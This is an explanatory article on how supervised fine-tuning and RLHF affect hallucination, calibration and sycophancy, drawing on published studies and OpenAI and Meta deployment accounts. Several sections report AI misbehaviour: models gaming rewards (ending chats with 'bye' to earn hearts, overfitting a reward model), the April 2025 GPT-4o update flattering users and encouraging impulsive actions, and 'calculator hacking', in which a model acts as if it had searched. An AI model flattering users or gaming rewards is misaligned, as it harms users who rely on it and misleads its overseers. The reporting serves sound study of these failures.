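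| Share of answers | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| True and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| True, told to decline if unsure | 43.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 61.0% |
| True and informative, told to decline if unsure | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, SFT made true answers far more common, but nearly all the increase came from answers that gave the user no information. The RLHF models gave more true answers, and almost all of them were informative. This result is the opposite of the closed-domain one and is the better evidence that RLHF can reduce errors.

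However, the advantage depends on the prompt and the model's size. When told to decline if unsure, the main InstructGPT model (the last column) gave false answers 39% of the time, compared with 15% for the SFT model. In human evaluations, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful and informative than GPT-3 of the same size. TruthfulQA also mostly tests whether a model repeats popular errors, so a model can learn to avoid those and still invent other facts, such as an obscure person's date of birth.

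### Why demonstrations might teach a model to guess

In a talk, John Schulman, then at OpenAI, gave a theoretical reason to expect SFT to cause that kind of invention. Goldberg (2023) restated and extended his argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The argument concerns questions that a model must answer from what it learned in pretraining, without a source text.

When a demonstration correctly answers a factual question and the model already knows the fact, SFT trains it to produce what it knows. If the model doesn't know the fact, SFT still raises the probability of the answer. The model may simply memorize that one fact, which does no harm. But SFT is supposed to teach behavior that carries over to new questions, so the model may also learn to give specific answers it doesn't know. Demonstration writers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the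 model has.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. A guess will sometimes be right, but guesses about unfamiliar facts are usually wrong, so over many questions the policy earns more by declining, provided that the scoring makes a wrong answer worse than no answer. Take a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

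$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only if $p$, the probability of being right, is above 0.5. At 30% confidence, answering loses 0.4 points on average, so the policy should decline. If wrong answers score 0, as declining does, the expected score is $p$, and guessing scores better on average than declining whenever there is any chance of being right.

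Goldberg notes that reinforcement learning cannot reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. One solution is to introduce the phrase with supervised fine-tuning and then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use it. This is a reason to combine the two methods rather than simply prefer reinforcement learning.

Commenters on the essay objected that InstructGPT's figures contradict its argument, since the SFT models hallucinated least. One commenter replied that SFT was ahead only at the largest size, and by a small margin. This claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's combined figures. If the three sizes counted equally, a gap at only one size would have to be about 28 points to produce the overall gap of 9.4. A better reply is that the figures come from tasks with a source text, which the essay's argument doesn't cover.

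The argument is weaker in assuming that the scorer can tell when an answer is wrong. Human raters miss many factual errors, so a reward model trained on their choices may reward a confident guess. Rewards can also teach cautious wording that has little to do with whether the model can answer correctly. OpenAI told its labelers to favor humility about uncertain matters, and the team suspects that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately.

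### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first half of the argument. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions generated from the Wikidata database, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked it each one 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly, which happened for 36% of the questions, and sorted the rest by how reliably the model answered them.

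The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. None of the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. A drop in accuracy therefore meant more false answers.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing all of them from the dataset barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy had fallen. Test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every 10% of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every 10% made up of known facts it had learned.

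The damage was clearest when all the training examples were of one kind. The table shows test accuracy, first on questions the base model had reliably answered correctly and then on all questions.

| Training examples | Reliably known questions: best stopping point | Reliably known questions: 50 passes | All questions: best stopping point | All questions: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known facts | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
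| Facts the model sometimes got right | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known facts | 95.0% | 73.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown facts | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had once answered reliably. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from training. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model less accurate about who founded an organization. This supports the claim that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), cites related evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

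The second half of the argument, that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain, has weaker support. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". After fine-tuning on this dataset, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Converting these results to outcomes per 100 questions lets us apply the two scoring rules.

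| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, −1 for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43.0 | −14.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 36.3 | 13.9 |

The relabeled model gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones than the model that always guesses, so it would rank lower on an ordinary accuracy test. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%, while the other model's had fallen to 38.8%.

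SFT can teach a model to decline questions when it doesn't know the answer, if the developer first finds out what the model knows, as Meta did with Llama 3. This takes a lot of computation. Gekhman's team generated more than 15 million answers to classify its dataset. The team's study used one model and short factual answers, so the size of the effect may differ for a general assistant.

Models can also learn to abstain through rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Training the models on abstention with SFT first sometimes helped them decline more of the questions they should, as Goldberg had suggested. But a program checked the answers, so the study did not test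 training with raters who overlook mistakes.

### Errors in longer answers

In a long answer, a model can add errors by including more facts. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined this in biographies using FActScore, an automatic measure that breaks a text into individual facts and calculates the share that are correct.

The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Letting the base model look up documents raised the share of correct facts in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But SFT on those biographies produced a model that scored 35.7% without the documents, while SFT on the base model's own biographies produced one that scored 37.9%. The difference was much larger with DPO. Training the model to prefer the document-based biographies over its own lowered the score to 23.5%, while using FActScore to choose both the preferred and the rejected text from its own attempts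 raised it to 41.6%. Accurate examples can evidently make a model less accurate if they contain facts it doesn't have.

The main experiment used the 70-billion-parameter version and general instructions. SFT used 3,200 human-written answers. For DPO, the SFT model judged which answers were better, so this stage used no human comparisons. The table includes Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with RLHF. The last two columns give the share of correct facts in answers to two other sets of factual requests.

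| Llama 2 70B | Biographies: facts correct | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – | – |
| SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Factuality-aware SFT and DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 48.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 | 39.3% | 47.5% |

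SFT and DPO each made the biographies less accurate, and SFT reduced accuracy more. SFT added 5.8 correct and 13.3 wrong facts per biography, and DPO added another 3.5 correct and 8.2 wrong, so only about 30% of the facts each stage added were correct. On Alpaca Fact, just over half of the facts DPO added were correct, and the overall share of correct facts rose. Whether the extra detail is worth the extra errors depends on the reader, but on general instructions GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 72.9% of the time.

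The factuality-aware version changed both stages. For requests that needed facts, SFT used answers from the base model instead of human ones. DPO then used extra pairs of answers, ranked for accuracy by a separate program that checked their claims against retrieved documents. Training only on those factual pairs after ordinary SFT raised the biography score from 44.7% to 47.1%, but the model lost to standard DPO in 59% of comparisons on general instructions. Combining the altered SFT with both the ordinary and factual pairs kept the win rate at about 51%. Part of the improvement came from saying less about little-known people.

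Llama 2 Chat had the most wrong facts of the models compared, which fits the concern that RLHF encourages long answers with more errors. But Meta also used different demonstrations and several rounds of training, so the result can't be attributed to Meta's human comparisons. The DPO results are relevant to RLHF mainly because human raters also tend to prefer longer answers.

### Calibration before and after post-training

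A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), multiple-choice answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. This measurement can help users decide which answers to check, but it compares two models, not two stages of training.

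In 2023, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the model was noticeably less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reprint the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and explain why pretraining favors calibration. If a model's high probabilities were all somewhat too high, scaling them down would reduce the pretraining loss (which SFT also uses), so pretraining tends to remove the mismatch.

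Reinforcement learning has no such tendency. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which are well calibrated. If the reward model scores the likelier answer 1 point higher, the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ gives it a probability of

$$\frac{0.7\, e^{2}}{0.7\, e^{2} + 0.3} \approx 0.95$$

The model is still right only 70% of the time on questions like this one, but its confidence is now 95%. Always choosing the likelier answer is a good way to earn reward, but it makes the model's probabilities a poor guide to its accuracy.

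Later measurements are consistent with this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version trained with SFT and then DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This comparison separates the training stages more clearly than the GPT-4 result does, although it used DPO instead of RLHF. The paper also found that base models with as few as a billion parameters could be well calibrated, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

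The chat format may also contribute to miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from a user. Part of the miscalibration therefore depends on how researchers ask the question.

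A tuned model can make fewer errors than its base model and still be poorly calibrated. If it is overconfident, users have less warning of which answers are wrong.

### Why training and benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin in pretraining and survive post-training for different reasons. Their account of pretraining starts from the observation that generating a valid answer is at least as hard as recognizing one. They imagine a test that mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If $\mathrm{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share it sorts wrongly, its rate of false output is at least

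$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

where $V$ is the largest number of valid responses to any question, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, there are two valid responses (the correct date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. A well-calibrated model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly must then produce false dates at least 19.5% of the time.

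Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to learn each one separately. For such facts, the paper links the error rate to the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in its training data was true.

The bound also implies that an error-free model must be badly calibrated in this sense. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would model ordinary text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Post-training could in principle remove them by moving the model away from its pretraining distribution.

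They attribute the failure to do so largely to how developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance could still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. A developer who selects the model with the highest scores will favor guessing, as the comparison of Gekhman's two models shows.

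*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same problem in four other benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. It adds that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests. With four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, compared with almost nothing on an open question.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. They want to add this rule to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing.

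*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies that better scoring cannot solve the problem because a language model has no way to detect that it lacks a basis for an answer, so "I don't know" is just another phrase it learns to produce in certain contexts. Gekhman's experiment is evidence against the strong form of this objection. The relabeled model's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, which would not have happened if its abstentions had been unrelated to its knowledge. The objection is more convincing as a warning about the limits of better scoring, since the same model was still wrong in 38% of the answers it gave.

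The benchmark argument also has little direct bearing on RLHF, because RLHF's rewards depend on raters, not benchmark scores. If raters penalized errors heavily and accepted honest admissions of ignorance, RLHF could discourage guessing even while benchmarks rewarded it. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much benchmark scores influence the training of any particular model.

### Measuring how often released models guess

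Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses a question set called AA-Omniscience to measure how often released models guess when they do not know a fact. It reports a "hallucination rate" for each model.

These rates are not the share of all answers that are false. The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}$$

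Users need to know a model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate. For example, a hypothetical model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 59 wrong and declines 41. Its hallucination rate is 59%, because it gave false answers to 59 of the 100 questions it didn't answer correctly. A second model answers 300 correctly, gets 77 wrong and declines 623, for a rate of 11%. The second model is much more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly, but it gives more false answers in total.

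Differences between released models in how often they decline to answer can't be attributed to SFT or RLHF, because developers use different base models, demonstrations and rewards, each of which can change this rate. DeepSeek published R1's scores on short factual questions at successive training stages, but reported only correct answers, so wrong answers can't be distinguished from refusals. To separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, a developer would have to give the same questions to the base, SFT and RLHF versions of one model and report right answers, wrong answers and refusals for each.

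## What released systems have shown

After release, developers can see how people react to a model when they use it for their own purposes, which shows how it works in practice better than a laboratory test can. But users normally see only the finished model, so developers can seldom tell from their reactions which effects came from SFT and which from RLHF.

### What developers can observe

Unlike the paid labelers in OpenAI's early studies, users usually see only one answer to each prompt.

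| Evidence | What the developer sees | Main difference from a laboratory comparison |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji reactions | Few people leave one, and they choose when to |
| Randomized trials (A/B tests) | Average behavior of two groups given different versions | The groups are comparable, but nobody checks the answers |
| Continued use | Whether people keep chatting or come back | Habit and other product features also matter |
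| Complaints and incident reports | Individual failures, some of them serious | There is no count of conversations that went well |

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart, or "Love" reaction. Users often left one to close a conversation warmly. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but they may simply have liked the chatbot from the start.

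Measures of continued use can also mislead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and tracks "engagement depth", the average use among people who used the product at all. If ten people send 10 messages each and ten others send 2 each, the average is 6. If the less active ten leave, the average rises to 10, although nobody is chatting more. The paper therefore also reports "breadth", which measures how regularly everyone in the group takes part.

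### Randomized trials at Meta

In a rare trial that isolated the effect of one reward, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether users would react to a response with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to that reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

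| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, not from users. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, so the model learned to end conversations. The version that gave hearts the most weight would have been chosen on hearts alone, but it repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish.

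The smaller gain, about 97 extra hearts per million prompts, is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval treats prompts as independent, although one person may have sent many, so the true range is probably wider. The training repeatedly selected the best of four answers under a KL penalty, which is closer to Llama 2's rejection sampling than to PPO. The trial is good evidence of what a reward based on human reactions can do, but it does not test SFT, because all three versions started from the same instruction-tuned model.

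Nie and colleagues trained their characters with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on a reward based mainly on annotators' preferences. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, left breadth of engagement almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. Before release, reward models had scored its responses above its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, and decided to keep such win rates below 65%. The next three versions did better, but the limit may not fully explain the improvement, because the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and data to curb version 12's heavy use of emojis.

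Some of the trials changed only part of the reinforcement learning stage. With the same starting model, training on prompts from users of the latest version raised depth by 10.6% compared with prompts from users of earlier versions. Replacing an online form of DPO with GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%. These results can help developers design the reinforcement learning stage, but they don't show how much that stage adds to SFT.

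### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

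According to the longer account, OpenAI made such updates by training a pretrained base model with SFT on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, followed the company's published rules for model behavior, and were liked by users. Human feedback was therefore only part of the reward. Staff tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model.

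The April update changed ChatGPT's memory, the freshness of its data and how OpenAI used feedback from users, adding a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not attribute the problem to the SFT data in either account.

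A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose training maximizes

$$r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{user}}$$

and the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while the user reward scores it 2 points above. With $w$ at 0.3, the candid answer still leads by 0.4 points. With $w$ at 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

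Before release, the update did well on most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

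The A/B test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI's trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the new reward trained the model to improve. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People usually rate an answer before they can find out whether its advice was good.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

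### What outsiders could establish

Users could show that ChatGPT was flattering them, but they could not show why. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to collections of examples and to a system prompt change that might have been responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the reward signals or compare versions of the model trained with and without the new signal.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that people in the A/B test had preferred the update and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that testers had not explicitly flagged the problem.

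The investigation also suggests that the reward OpenAI introduced in April can't explain the whole problem. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI's first account also presents thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so it is unclear how much of that reward was new. OpenAI's explanation remains plausible, because Meta's controlled trial showed that rewarding user reactions can change a model's manner. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither of its accounts reports a training run with the new signal removed.

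Incident reports reveal harms that average ratings hide, but they cannot show how often a model causes those harms or which stage of training is responsible. Journalists found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. OpenAI had received troubling messages from users in March, before the April update. It later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparison group, this estimate does not show how many people ChatGPT had made worse.

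### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, add an early trial for volunteers and announce even small updates.

Recent releases show evidence of progress on behavior and testing. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less validating than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports tests for deceptive behavior, as well as tests for forbidden content on prompts representative of real use.

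OpenAI researchers also developed a way to simulate a model's deployment before release, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They take the beginnings of real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and use another model to count 20 kinds of misbehavior. The list includes reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional dependence, but it has no separate category for sycophancy.

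The method still misses changes. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, slightly below the 12.6 for GPT-5.2, but the rate after release was 32.1. Across all 20 categories, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change, although they were better for most categories that changed substantially.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its central promise, because publishing test scores does not show whether a bad score would stop a popular update. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5%.

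### A habit that reached the demonstrations

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities. One of these, "Nerdy", led to a better documented failure, in which OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's account of the cause, reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses.

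OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher. Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for that personality. But use of the words grew at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt, so the habit had spread to answers the reward did not apply to.

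SFT may then have reinforced the habit. Developers reuse model-written answers as demonstrations, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. A habit that begins in reinforcement learning can therefore enter the next model's demonstrations and become more common in that model's answers before its own reinforcement learning begins.

The evidence for the reward's role is stronger than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o, because OpenAI compared answers to the same task and tracked the habit during training. SFT's contribution is less certain. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. But its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so both the old reward and the contaminated demonstrations could have contributed. OpenAI later removed the reward and also filtered the data, so the effect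 of one change can't be separated from the effect of the other. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human judgments, so the case is better evidence about how rewards and demonstrations interact than about RLHF specifically.

### Why releases seldom isolate one stage

Released systems reveal failures that tests miss, partly because they handle far more conversations and partly because users bring situations that nobody thought to test. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and with GPT-5.4 it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a test of 1,000 typical prompts would contain about a third of a case on average, while a million real conversations would contain hundreds.

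The same variety makes causes hard to isolate. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI had updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods, and users' requests may also have changed. A rise in complaints after an update may therefore have causes other than the new training.

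A randomized trial removes differences between users, but if the new version has different demonstrations, rewards, memory and system prompt, the trial measures only their combined effect. A trial of the SFT and RLHF versions of one model would avoid this problem, but replaying real conversations through both would be a safer first step because no user would have to rely on the weaker model.
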